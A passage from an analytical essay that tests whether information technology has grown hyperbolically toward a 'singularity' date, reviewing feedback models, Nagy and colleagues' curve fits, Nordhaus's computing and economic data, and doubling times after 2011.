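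This is a problem for estimating a blow-up date by extending a falling doubling time to zero. In the A² example with rounds of equal length, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last, but there is no blow-up date. If progress comes in rounds, anyone who extends the line to zero also assumes that the rounds get shorter without limit.

Li and colleagues proved a related result for the idea-production equation. They assumed that new software takes a fixed time D to deploy, so that today's research labour depends on A as it was D ago:

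dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) (k A(t−D))^λ

Writing B for A^β turns this into dB/dt = C B(t−D)^r, where C is a constant. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values that B has already reached. These are finite, so B stays finite throughout that period and, by the same argument, throughout every later one. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore removes the pole. If r is above 1, growth is then roughly double exponential, the kind Kurzweil preferred. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not cover a system in which some improvements also take effect at once.

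Generation times could still produce a pole if they kept shrinking, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring them arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that a generation takes decades when it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months when it requires a better way to train a model, and seconds when it requires only a change to the software around a finished model. The fastest generations improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out unless the slower ones also make progress.

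The continuous equations may still fit well for a long time, as Ord accepts. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, but a smooth curve describes the feedback well enough for most purposes. A smooth curve could also describe the growth of technology well enough while generation times fall regularly.

Suppose that the first round takes a year, each later round is 10% shorter, and each raises A by 20%. Infinitely many rounds then take ten years in total, and the values of A at the end of each round lie exactly on a hyperbola with ε = 0.58. Now suppose that no round can take less than a week. This changes nothing for the first 9.8 years, in which A grows about a thousandfold. After that, A grows by 20% a week. On the hyperbola's blow-up date, 67 days later, A is a little over 5,000 times its starting value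 and still growing by 20% a week, even though the hyperbola fitted the first 9.8 years exactly.

### The same curve without feedback

Nagy and colleagues derived the same family of curves from the timing of inventions, without assuming that computers help to design computers. They suppose that a record-breaking innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last of them is ready, so its arrival time is the latest of many random times. If the requirements are numerous and sufficiently independent, extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, gives the probability F(t) that all of them are ready by time t.

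To get from this probability to performance, they define cost as 1 divided by performance and assume that it depends only on F(t). They also assume that cost is never negative, that it falls as F(t) rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the cost function has to turn products into sums. Apart from a constant factor, only the logarithm does this, which gives

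performance = −1 / log F(t)

An innovation is expensive, in this model, when it would be surprising to have it so early.

The curve's pole comes from the assumption that every requirement must be ready by a certain date. Suppose there are n requirements, each equally likely to become ready at any moment up to a final date tc. Then F(t) = (t/tc)^n, and near the final date performance is close to tc / (n (tc − t)), a hyperbola with ε = 1. If there is no final date and each unfinished requirement has the same chance of becoming ready every year, performance grows exponentially in the long run. If very long delays are common enough, growth is slower than exponential.

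This seems a weaker explanation of the history of computing than feedback. It is hard to see why the price of a disk should measure how surprising its timing is, or why there should be a final date. Nagy and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation, but that possibility means a hyperbola in the data is not by itself evidence of feedback.

The two mechanisms would respond differently to an interruption. Suppose all work on computers stopped for five years and then resumed. With feedback, the growth rate depends on the level of the technology, so growth would resume at its old rate and the pole would come five years later. In the timing model, performance depends only on the calendar, so the date would not change. One cannot tell from a smooth record which mechanism is right. That would require an interrupted record, or direct evidence of how much each generation of computers contributed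 to designing the next and how long that took.

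## Fitting the curve and reading off a date

You can calculate a blow-up date without knowing the mechanism. If growth follows the power law, two doubling times are enough. Take an invented technology with a doubling time of 4 years in 1960 and 2 years in 2000:

1. The doubling time fell by 2 years in 40, so its slope is −2/40 = −0.05, or about 18 days a year.
2. At that pace the remaining 2 years run out after another 2/0.05 = 40 years, so tc is 2040.
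3. The slope equals −ε ln 2, so ε is 0.05/0.693, or about 0.072.

This calculation assumes that the doubling time falls linearly, but other curves fit the same two doubling times. On a double exponential, the doubling time falls by 1.7% a year and is still 1 year in 2040. On a piecewise exponential, it could be 4 years until 1980 and 2 years from then on. The table shows how many times the technology has doubled since 1960 on each curve.

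| Year | Hyperbola | Double exponential | Piecewise exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| 2020 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| 2030 | 41.6 | 34.1 | 30.0 |
| 2039 | 87.6 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| 2040 | Infinite | 43.3 | 35.0 |

In 2000, after roughly fourteen doublings, the three curves are only about one doubling apart. In 2020 the gap is still less than three doublings. Most of the difference appears in the last ten years before the pole, so an analyst working in 2000 would have to choose between the curves using very small differences.

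### From a list of machines to a fitted curve

With real data, the first step is to build the record series by sorting the machines by date and keeping each one that beats everything before it. A single overstated value can cause lasting errors, because every later machine that falls short of it drops out of the series. Nagy and colleagues removed a 2001 AlphaServer from Koh and Magee's data after Magee confirmed that its entry contained errors.

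Plotting the doubling time against the date is difficult because record-breaking machines arrive irregularly. The doubling time between two records is the number of years between them, times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their values. Suppose the record is 1,000 in 1990, 1,900 in 1992, 2,100 in 1993 and 4,200 in 1994. The doubling times for the three gaps are 2.2 years, 6.9 years and 1 year, which are too scattered to fit a line to. Averaging over longer stretches gives steadier values, but somebody has to choose the stretches.

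It is better to fit a curve to all the records at once and calculate the doubling times from the curve. Koh and Magee had fitted the simplest one, a straight line through the logarithms of the data:

log y = α + βt + noise

Here y is the performance metric, t is the date, α sets the starting level and β is the constant growth rate. This regression assumes that the trend is linear, that deviations from it are independent of one another, that they are about equally large throughout, and that they are normally distributed. Nagy and colleagues checked the residuals for each of the six series and found that the first two assumptions did not hold, but kept the other two.

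To let the trend bend, they used a family of transformations that the statisticians George Box and David Cox published in 1964. It replaces log y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, which gets closer and closer to log y as λ approaches zero. Setting this equal to α + βt and solving for y gives

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

This is the power-law solution from the first section in different notation, with λ = −ε. Growth is exponential in the limit at λ = 0, slower above zero and superexponential below it. When λ is below zero, y becomes infinite at

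tc = −(α + 1/λ) / β

We can check the formula on the invented technology. If we count time from 1960 and set the technology's level in that year to 1, α is 0 and β is the growth rate in 1960, which is ln 2 / 4 = 0.1733. The value of 1/λ is −13.86. The formula then gives 13.86/0.1733 = 80 years after 1960, which is 2040 again.

An analyst who fits this family of curves can find that growth was exponential or slower. But if λ comes out below zero, the fit will have a blow-up date, because every superexponential curve in the family has one. The charts in which Nagy and colleagues extend the doubling time to zero need some care for the same reason. The doubling times in these charts come from the fitted curve, so they fall in a straight line whatever the data look like.

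### Records that share their errors

The other failed assumption was independence. If an unusually good disk puts the record well above the trend in one year, the next record is likely to be above the trend too, since it has to beat that disk. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed the deviations to be correlated, with a covariance that fades as the records get further apart:

covariance = σ² exp(−|t − t′| / ρ)

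Here t and t′ are the dates of the two records, σ² is the variance of a single deviation and ρ is the time over which a deviation fades. If ρ is 5 years, the deviations of two records a year apart have a correlation of 0.82, which falls to 0.37 at five years and 0.14 at ten. The group tried three other ways for the correlation to fade and chose this one because it fitted best.

Ignoring the correlation would make the data look more informative than they are. Averaging two independent deviations reduces the typical error by 29%, but with a correlation of 0.82 the reduction is less than 5%, so the second record adds little. A series with many records close together may therefore contain much less information about the trend than the same number of independent records would, and the error bars have to account for this.

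Nagy and colleagues then fitted each of the six series separately, estimating three parameters for the curve (α, β and λ) and two for the noise (σ² and ρ).

### Six accelerating series and no usable date

λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series. Storage, bandwidth and computing had all grown faster than exponentially, both per unit and per dollar. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century, which matters because a slight bend is easier to detect over a hundred years than over thirty.

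The group also calculated a blow-up date and an approximate standard error for each series. They judged the errors "much too large to enable any meaningful timing of these singularities", though they thought more data might change this.

A fit can clearly show acceleration without providing a date, because the time left until the pole is 1 / (ε × growth rate). Suppose we know only that ε lies between 0.04 and 0.10. This rules out an exponential, but if the technology currently grows at 35% a year, the pole could be anywhere from 29 to 71 years away.

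### Fitting the rivals

Rejecting the exponential does not mean that the hyperbola is right, so Nagy and colleagues fitted two other accelerating curves to the same data with the same kind of noise. One was Kurzweil's double exponential:

log y = ζ + exp(η + θt)

The other was a piecewise exponential, made of two straight lines on a logarithmic chart that meet at a break date τ:

log y = α + βt up to τ

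log y = α + βt + γ(t − τ) after τ

The growth rate is β before the break and β + γ after it. They estimated τ from the data along with the other parameters.

With the two noise parameters included, the plain exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the piecewise exponential has six. Extra parameters usually improve a curve's fit even when they are meaningless, so a fair comparison has to penalize them.

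The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a curve by how well it fits the data and adds a penalty for every parameter, which is larger when there are more data points. The curve with the lowest score wins. As a formula:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of data points) − 2 × log likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. With 30 data points, for example, one more parameter adds 3.4 points to the penalty, and it must make the data about 5.5 times as probable to offset them. The older Akaike criterion adds 2 points per parameter however many data points there are, so a factor of 2.7 is enough. Nagy and colleagues tried both criteria and got similar results.

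| Comparison | Result across the six series |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola against plain exponential | Exponential rejected in all six |
| Piecewise against plain exponential | Exponential rejected in all six |
| Piecewise against hyperbola | Piecewise has the better BIC in five; the hyperbola wins for kilobits per second |
| Hyperbola against double exponential | Hyperbola has the better BIC in four |

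The hyperbola, the only one of the four curves with a blow-up date, came second overall. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences in score too small to rank the three accelerating curves and called the results inconclusive.

Three of the same four researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, gave a more enthusiastic account in their extended abstract. They write that the hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential "more often than not". That is true, at four times out of six, but they leave out the piecewise exponential, which fitted better than the hyperbola five times out of six.

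However, the piecewise curve's lead may be partly luck. A program that can try every year as the break date will often find one where random variation in the data looks like a change of slope. The BIC penalizes τ as if it were an ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for such a search. The same problem affects the test of the piecewise curve against the plain exponential, although the separate test of λ, which involves no break date, also rejects the exponential.

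Nagy and colleagues had another objection to the piecewise curve. Although it scored best, they expected it to predict poorly and trusted it least for forecasting, because a technology that has had two trends could have a third, and the curve does not show when the next break will come.

The choice of curves also limits what a comparison can find. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) compares four curves on 800 years of progress in small arms: an exponential, two curves whose logarithms rise with the square and the cube of time, and a double exponential. None of them has a pole, so the comparison could not have produced a blow-up date. The quadratic version is a useful rival to include. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, as in Ord's earlier example.

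AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* plotted the product of bandwidth and distance from 1840 to 2015 on a doubly logarithmic scale, where a double exponential is a straight line, and a straight line fitted the data well. The researchers had read the data off a chart by Agrawal, who treated progress as exponential. Neither an exponential nor a double exponential has a pole, but a good fit to either curve does not by itself rule one out.

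### Choosing the break dates

Someone can also produce a piecewise exponential by looking at a chart and deciding where the line bends, as the computer scientist Jim Gray did in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999). He divided computer performance per dollar into three growth curves without naming a statistical test for the divisions. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

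Gray did not calculate a blow-up date, and an estimate from his figures could have been badly wrong. If we place each doubling time at the middle of its period, we get 7 years in 1925, 2.3 years in 1970 and 1 year in 1992. A line through the first two points reaches zero in 1992, when, by Gray's figures, doubling still took a year. A line through the last two reaches zero in 2009.

Nagy and colleagues cited Jurvetson's warning about segments as their reason for estimating the break date from the data. The economist William Nordhaus had also done this, with a much larger collection of machines, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). His 253 devices range from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, computing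 power grew by a factor of about 2 trillion, and computing became 73 trillion times cheaper relative to the price of an hour's work.

Nordhaus looked for a break in the trend using a Chow test, which checks whether a trend has the same coefficients before and after a given date. The most likely year for the break was 1944, although the neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Before the Second World War, computing improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Afterwards, the price of computing fell by at least 20% a year in every decade.

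This break may have come from the data rather than the technology. Nordhaus considers the estimates for machines before 1945 subject to large errors, with sources disagreeing by up to a factor of three. His measure of performance also changes at about the same date, from the speed of addition to broader measures such as instructions per second.

Neither seems able to explain a break of this size. An error of a factor of three, spread over the 94 years from 1850 to 1944, changes the average growth rate by only 1.2 percentage points a year. To check the measures, Nordhaus had a modern personal computer do the old tasks. It performed a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. By a formula of Moravec's based on such arithmetic, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. By Nordhaus's index, which links all the different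 measures, it was 410 billion times as powerful, so the change of measure had not created much false growth.

But a break in 1944 does not mean that the trend changed only once, from one exponential to another. In a second analysis, Nordhaus allowed the trend to change every ten years from 1945. The table shows the continuously compounded rate at which the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell in each period. Each halving time is ln 2 divided by that rate.

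| Period | Price fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The only two clear accelerations came in 1945 and 1985.

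The halving time of the price is also the doubling time of computing per dollar, so if growth were hyperbolic, it would fall steadily towards zero. In Nordhaus's data it fell sharply around the war, doubled over the next three decades, fell sharply again and then rose slightly. This looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth curve with a pole. Gray treats 1955 to 1985 as a single period, which hides the slowdown by averaging halving times of 1.6, 1.9 and 3.2 years into one figure.

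I would not count this as strong evidence against the hyperbola, though. Nordhaus fitted 235 machines of all kinds, whereas Nagy and colleagues used only the record-holders. Part of the slowdown could come from the mix of machines in his sample, and he writes that he could not determine exactly when or why the slowdown happened. The data are also thin around the sharp break at the time of the war. Nordhaus investigated 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them.

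The table shows that the date depends heavily on which periods are chosen. If we again place each halving time at the middle of its period, those for 1945–1955 and 1985–1995 give a pole around 2052, while those for 1975–1985 and 1995–2006 give one around 2012. The halving time gets longer between the last two periods, so they give no pole.

Nordhaus and Nagy's group also disagreed about what a break means. Nordhaus thought his break marked a real change in the history of computing, but Nagy and colleagues explicitly declined to interpret their break dates as technological revolutions.

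### Could it be an exponential after all?

Several researchers still describe the long-run growth of information technology as exponential. Part of the disagreement is over what "exponential" means. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that Kurzweil uses the word loosely, while critics such as Ilkka Tuomi mean a strictly constant growth rate. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series for instructions per second per dollar with newer machines and called the result a continuing exponential. Nagy and colleagues had rejected the exponential for the same metric, but the post does not formally compare curves. A gentle bend is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

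A more serious objection concerns the noise. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), two large studies from 2016, one by Magee and colleagues and one by Farmer and Lafond, agree that technological progress is best described as a random walk around an exponential. Farmer had also worked on the superexponential study.

In a random walk, each surprise has a permanent effect. If a breakthrough puts a technology 20% ahead of schedule, it stays 20% ahead until another surprise moves it. These permanent surprises can add up to something that looks like a bend. In the model of Nagy and colleagues, deviations fade and the record returns to the curve.

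The invented technology from the start of this section shows how large the effect could be. In 1980, its hyperbola is at less than half the level of an exponential with the same values in 1960 and 2000. If the true trend were exponential and random shocks of typically 20% a year accumulated around it, about one in ten records with those same start and end points would be at least that far below the exponential in 1980. Someone who assumed that deviations fade quickly could easily mistake one of these records for a hyperbola.

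The model of Nagy and colleagues can behave like a random walk if ρ is much longer than the record, and they estimated ρ from the data. But it is hard to estimate how slowly deviations fade from a short record, so their rejection of the exponential is probably less secure than the significance tests imply. For the longest series, I still think acceleration is more likely, because Nordhaus's growth rates before and after the war differ so much.

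The two findings may also be compatible. The studies behind the random-walk result mostly follow individual technologies, while Koh and Magee's series combine several technologies with the same function. If magnetic tape and magnetic disks each improve at a constant rate, but disks improve faster, the record for storage as a whole will accelerate when disks overtake tape. The record would then be a piecewise exponential with a new piece for each technology, and its next doubling time would depend on whatever replaces disks.

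The proper way to compare curves is to fit them to the early part of a record and see how well they predict the rest. Nagy and colleagues, who had called fits to past data unreliable, published such an out-of-sample test for a wide range of products in 2013. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports that the most accurate rule was Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. Moore's law, meaning a plain exponential in time, was a close second over horizons of up to a few decades. The two rules are equivalent if production grows exponentially, as it did for many of the products.

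## What storage, computing and networks did after the fits

Data from after 2011, when Nagy and colleagues published their fits, allow an out-of-sample test without new curve-fitting. Their hyperbola and Kurzweil's double exponential both imply that doubling times keep shrinking. If doubling times have lengthened instead, that counts against both curves, but not against a piecewise exponential, which can fit a slowdown by adding another segment.

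### The world's capacity from 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's machines, the best available, ends just before the test begins, but it shows which functions were speeding up at that point. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, from telephone subscriptions to paper production. In their updated figures, stored information grew by 25% a year between 1986 and 2007, while the world economy grew by about 6%.

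An average over 21 years cannot show acceleration, but the inventory has totals for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, so we can calculate a doubling time for each seven-year period. The first three rows of the table use the totals published in 2011, and the last row uses the 2012 update.

| Doubling time in years | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
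| Two-way telecommunication | 9.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| General-purpose computing | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| All computing, including graphics chips and controllers | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

When the results came out, Hilbert told USC Annenberg in *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world* that these capacities were "growing at exponential rates". That is roughly right for storage, whose doubling time ended close to where it began. Growth in general-purpose computing sped up in the 1990s and slowed after 2000. Only telecommunication and total computing had doubling times that fell in the 1990s and again after 2000.

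Telecommunication growth looks like a typical hyperbola. A curve through the last three totals has ε = 0.34 and a blow-up date in 2010. Better compression explains little of the growth. Between 1986 and 2007, it only tripled what the same equipment could carry, while the total grew about 230-fold.

Most of the acceleration in two-way telecommunication came from adding fast-growing internet traffic to slower-growing traffic. According to the 2011 inventory, the internet carried 1% of two-way telecommunication in 1993, 51% in 2000 and 97% in 2007. Multiplying these shares by the totals shows that internet traffic doubled about every 0.9 years in the 1990s and every 1.2 years after 2000, so its growth slowed while growth in the total sped up. By 2007 the internet made up almost all of the total, so this source of acceleration had run out.

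The makeup of total computing changed similarly, as graphics chips overtook the small controllers inside cars and appliances in the mid-1990s. Its apparent blow-up date also depended on which years were fitted. A hyperbola through the totals for 1986, 1993 and 2000 becomes infinite around 2022, while one through those for 1993, 2000 and 2007 does so around 2103.

### Doubling times before and after

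Supercomputers have one of the cleanest long records, because the TOP500 list has ranked them twice a year since 1993 on the same benchmark. The fastest machine performed 60 billion operations per second in June 1993, 8.2 quadrillion in June 2011 and 1.8 quintillion in November 2025. The top speed doubled every 1.1 years before the fits appeared and every 1.9 years afterwards. Even if growth had only continued at the old exponential rate, the leading machine of November 2025 would have been nearly 60 times as fast as it was.

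In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus used this record to forecast that supercomputers would reach 10^18 operations per second, his upper estimate for the human brain, by 2017. His starting figure for the fastest machine of 2015, 3.4 × 10^17, was ten times too high. His 2017 revision gives the correct speed for 2016, 9.3 × 10^16, but keeps the 2017 date. At the 82% annual growth he cites, supercomputers starting from the correct speed would reach 10^18 in 2020. The first machine on the list to pass 10^18 was Frontier, in Tennessee, in 2022.

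Growth in disk storage per dollar slowed much more. A gigabyte of disk space cost roughly ten dollars in 2000. The storage company Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk, paid about 11 cents in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022. Storage per dollar thus doubled every 1.4 years from 2000 to 2009, but every 4.4 years from 2009 to 2022. Correcting for inflation shortens the second figure to a little under four years. This is a fairly direct test of one of the six original series, bits per dollar. A cheaper technology could have continued the trend, as disks once did after tape, but flash memory still cost more per bit than disks.

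Nordhaus's older price index implies that computing per dollar doubled every 1.1 years between 1995 and 2006. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, later examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The two studies cover different machines and count different operations, so the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain.

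Network growth has also slowed recently. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, estimated that international internet bandwidth grew by 35% in 2020 and 22% in 2024. These figures measure capacity between countries, so they do not continue Hilbert and López's series, which counts the information people actually sent.

| Series | Early window | Doubling time | Late window | Doubling time |
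|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2011 | 1.1 years | 2011–2025 | 1.9 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Disk storage per dollar | 2000–2009 | 1.4 years | 2009–2022 | 4.4 years |
| International bandwidth | 2020 | 2.3 years | 2024 | 3.5 years |
| Total computing capacity | 2000–2007, all machines | 1.0 year | Since 2019, Nvidia chips only | 0.8 years |

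The table omits the number of transistors on a chip because its doubling time has hardly changed. *What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) gives a doubling time of about two years, the same figure Moore settled on in 1975. Hyperbolic growth would have required the doubling time to shrink over that period.

One reason for the slowdown in computing is heat. Until the early 2000s, manufacturers could keep raising a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second. Beyond a certain speed, chips produced more heat than they could withstand, so engineers put several slower processors on each chip. Nordhaus noticed the slowdown but thought that parallel computing, large clusters and better software had made up for it in many applications. That may be true of how fast users get results, but it is less convincing for cost, because connecting many chips does not make each one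 cheaper.

Growth rates therefore fell in four of the five series in the table, whereas both a hyperbola and a double exponential require them to rise. The earlier acceleration may still have been real, since the hyperbola may have described growth well until about 2005 and then stopped applying long before its pole.

### Better machines or more of them

Total computing capacity is the exception in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months.

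This growth comes from better performance per dollar and higher spending. Performance per dollar that doubles every 2.5 years improves by 32% a year. If that rate still held, spending would have to grow by roughly 74% a year to explain the rest, since 1.32 × 1.74 is 2.3. But the general figure for graphics processors leaves out the speed AI chips gained by working with less precise numbers, so better chips probably account for more of the growth than this rough calculation suggests, and spending for less.

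Total capacity can accelerate even when the technology improves at a steady rate. Suppose that performance per dollar rises by 32% a year and that buyers increase their spending by 10% a year. Total capacity then doubles every 1.9 years. If buyers start increasing their spending by 74% a year, the doubling time falls to ten months, although performance per dollar is still rising by 32% a year. A hyperbola fitted across that change would give a blow-up date that resulted from the buyers' decision to spend more.

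Spending can also raise the price of technology. In late 2025, memory chips ran short as manufacturers moved production towards the fast memory that AI servers need. Prices of ordinary memory rose steeply, and in December the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The number of bits a dollar could buy fell, so it had no doubling time during that period.

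A series of record low prices hides this, because a year in which memory doubles in price looks the same as a year in which the price doesn't change. When prices fall to a new low, the record looks like fresh progress. The shortage is too brief to be much evidence about a hundred-year trend, but it shows that demand for AI can slow the fall in memory prices, on which AI depends.

### Is the growth of data an S-curve?

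Some authors accept that information has grown very fast but expect this growth to level off. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, repeats Modis's S-curve argument, but his own reason for expecting a limit is the supply of electricity. He cites an estimate that information technology uses 2% of the world's electricity. If the energy needed per byte stayed the same, data could double only five or six more times before the internet used all of it.

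The energy ceiling depends almost entirely on the assumption of constant efficiency. Nordhaus compares ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, with a desktop computer and finds that the power needed for a given rate of computation fell by a factor of about 10^13, or 43 halvings. Efficiency cannot improve forever, so energy does eventually set a ceiling, but we cannot locate it without knowing how efficient machines will become.

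Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, tried to calculate the ceiling from the data. He took seven estimates of how much digital data the world produces in a year, rising from 186 exabytes (billion billion bytes) in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012, and fitted two curves:

- an exponential, V = 44.4 × e^(0.404 (T − 2002))
- a logistic, V = 13,202 / (1 + 391 × e^(−0.451 (T − 2002)))

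V is the volume in exabytes and T is the year. The logistic curve levels off at 13.2 zettabytes (13,200 exabytes) a year. It reaches half that level in 2015 and 90% of it by 2020.

Both curves fit the data very closely, with correlations of 0.9997 for the exponential and 0.9999 for the logistic. But for 2020 the exponential gives 64 zettabytes and the logistic gives 12. The market research company IDC later estimated that people and machines had created or copied 64.2 zettabytes that year, almost exactly the exponential's figure and nearly five times the logistic's predicted permanent ceiling.

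These numbers don't establish that the exponential fits better, because they are not measurements in the usual sense. Makarenko lists as his sources two publications from May 2009 and Hilbert and López's inventory, which ends in 2007. His totals for 2009 to 2012 must therefore have been forecasts, so more than half of his data points came from someone else's model. IDC's "global datasphere", the source of many popular charts of rapid data growth, also combines estimates of past years with projections. When an exponential fitted to earlier projections agrees with a later estimate of this kind, part of the agreement may come from the way the estimates are made.

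Similar figures can also measure different things. IDC estimated 281 exabytes for 2007, counting the data that people created and sent, in ordinary binary digits. Hilbert and López estimated 295 exabytes for the same year, but they counted what the world's storage devices could hold, in fully compressed bits. Joining the two series would produce a smooth curve that doesn't measure any single quantity.

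Makarenko also checked his curves by extending them back to the year in which the world produced a single bit of digital data. He compared the result with 1883, the average date of a handful of inventions from the telegraph to the first computers. The exponential gives 1885 and the logistic 1898, so the exponential, which he rejects, does better on his own test. The test means little, since telegraph operators were already sending far more than one bit a year by then.

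Makarenko rejects the exponential because in 2342 it would produce more bits than there are particles in the universe. This is a good argument that the growth must end before 2342, but it gives no reason to expect the end around 2020. When a logistic is fitted before its halfway point, the estimate of the ceiling depends on a slight slowdown in growth, and Makarenko's last data point was at only 19% of his ceiling.

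He writes that the growth rate of volume is increasing, but in his figures it fell from 72% in 2007 to 47% in 2012. Whatever one thinks of the logistic, these totals would not support a hyperbola.

### Has computing accelerated the whole economy?

Perhaps the place to look for a singularity is everything that uses computers, rather than the computer industry itself. Nordhaus's 2015 paper looked for one in American economic data. He defines the "Singularity" as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, not a date at which anything becomes infinite.

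Whether cheap computing can have this effect depends, in his model, on how easily it can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Computing cannot replace food, and factories still need workers, energy and materials. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computers by using so many more of them that computers take a growing share of total spending. If it is below 1, computers take a shrinking share as they get cheaper, and further progress in computing eventually has little effect on the economy.

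Nordhaus calls capital that processes information "information capital". If it improves at a constant rate h and replaces labour easily enough, it ends up doing nearly all the work. Output then pays for more information capital, which produces more output. The growth rate of the economy approaches

growth rate = h + b e^(ht)

where b depends on how much people save and how productive the capital was to begin with. In a simulation with h at 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages rise enormously too, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income.

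Nordhaus correctly describes this growth as unbounded, but output is still finite on every date. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential. Even if the economy passed all his tests, the results would not be evidence of a pole, a date at which output becomes infinite.

The tests check whether the United States shows the signs the model predicts. He dropped two of the tests in 2017 and added two others.

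| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| The capital stock outgrows output | It fell slowly relative to output | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
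| Capital gets cheaper ever faster relative to wages (2015 only) | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Wages grow faster and faster (2015 only) | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |
| Capital replaces labour easily (2017 only) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Industries outside computing show hidden gains (2017 only) | No broad acceleration | Negative |

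The figures for information's share of capital add together his categories for information-processing equipment and intellectual property, such as software and research.

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, and found that they mostly were not. Across up to 89 categories of spending, some with data from 1929, the shift slightly favoured goods that were not getting cheaper, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

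Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to get a date. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it reaches 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80%.

Neither positive result is strong. Nordhaus doesn't know why capital's share has risen and suspects that housing or measurement errors explain part of the rise. Information's share doubled between 1960 and 1990 but rose by only one percentage point in the next 22 years, when computers and the internet spread widely. It would reach 80% around the middle of the next century at the pace since 1960, but would take more than 400 years at the pace since 1990.

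The strongest objection from Silicon Valley was that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was booming but nobody had a good way to measure it. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and if it makes an airline more efficient, the gain shows up in the airline's own productivity figures. He estimated the unmeasured value of personal internet use at 135 billion dollars in 2015, which would add 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. His arithmetic seems to be wrong, because the assumptions he lists (245 million adults, half an hour a day, a net value of nine dollars an hour) give about 400 billion dollars. But even that would add only about 0.1 points a year, which is too little to change his conclusion.

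The date of 2100 is much less certain than the finding that nothing had accelerated by 2014, because it comes from extending about fifteen years of data on capital's share in a straight line for another 85 years. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a rather opinionated model. The commenter still took the tests as evidence against an early singularity and put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. Tom Davidson, whose report on explosive growth is the subject of *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, read the results more narrowly. He thought this kind of evidence made transformative growth unlikely by 2050 but was of little use for judging later dates.

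Another limitation is that the tests detect a change only after it has begun to spread through the economy. If machines suddenly became able to replace most workers, the capital share and productivity figures for the years before would look ordinary. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus still concludes that the Singularity is not near, but he calls the conclusion tentative and proposes repeating the tests as new data come in, to give early warning.

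## How uncertain the date is

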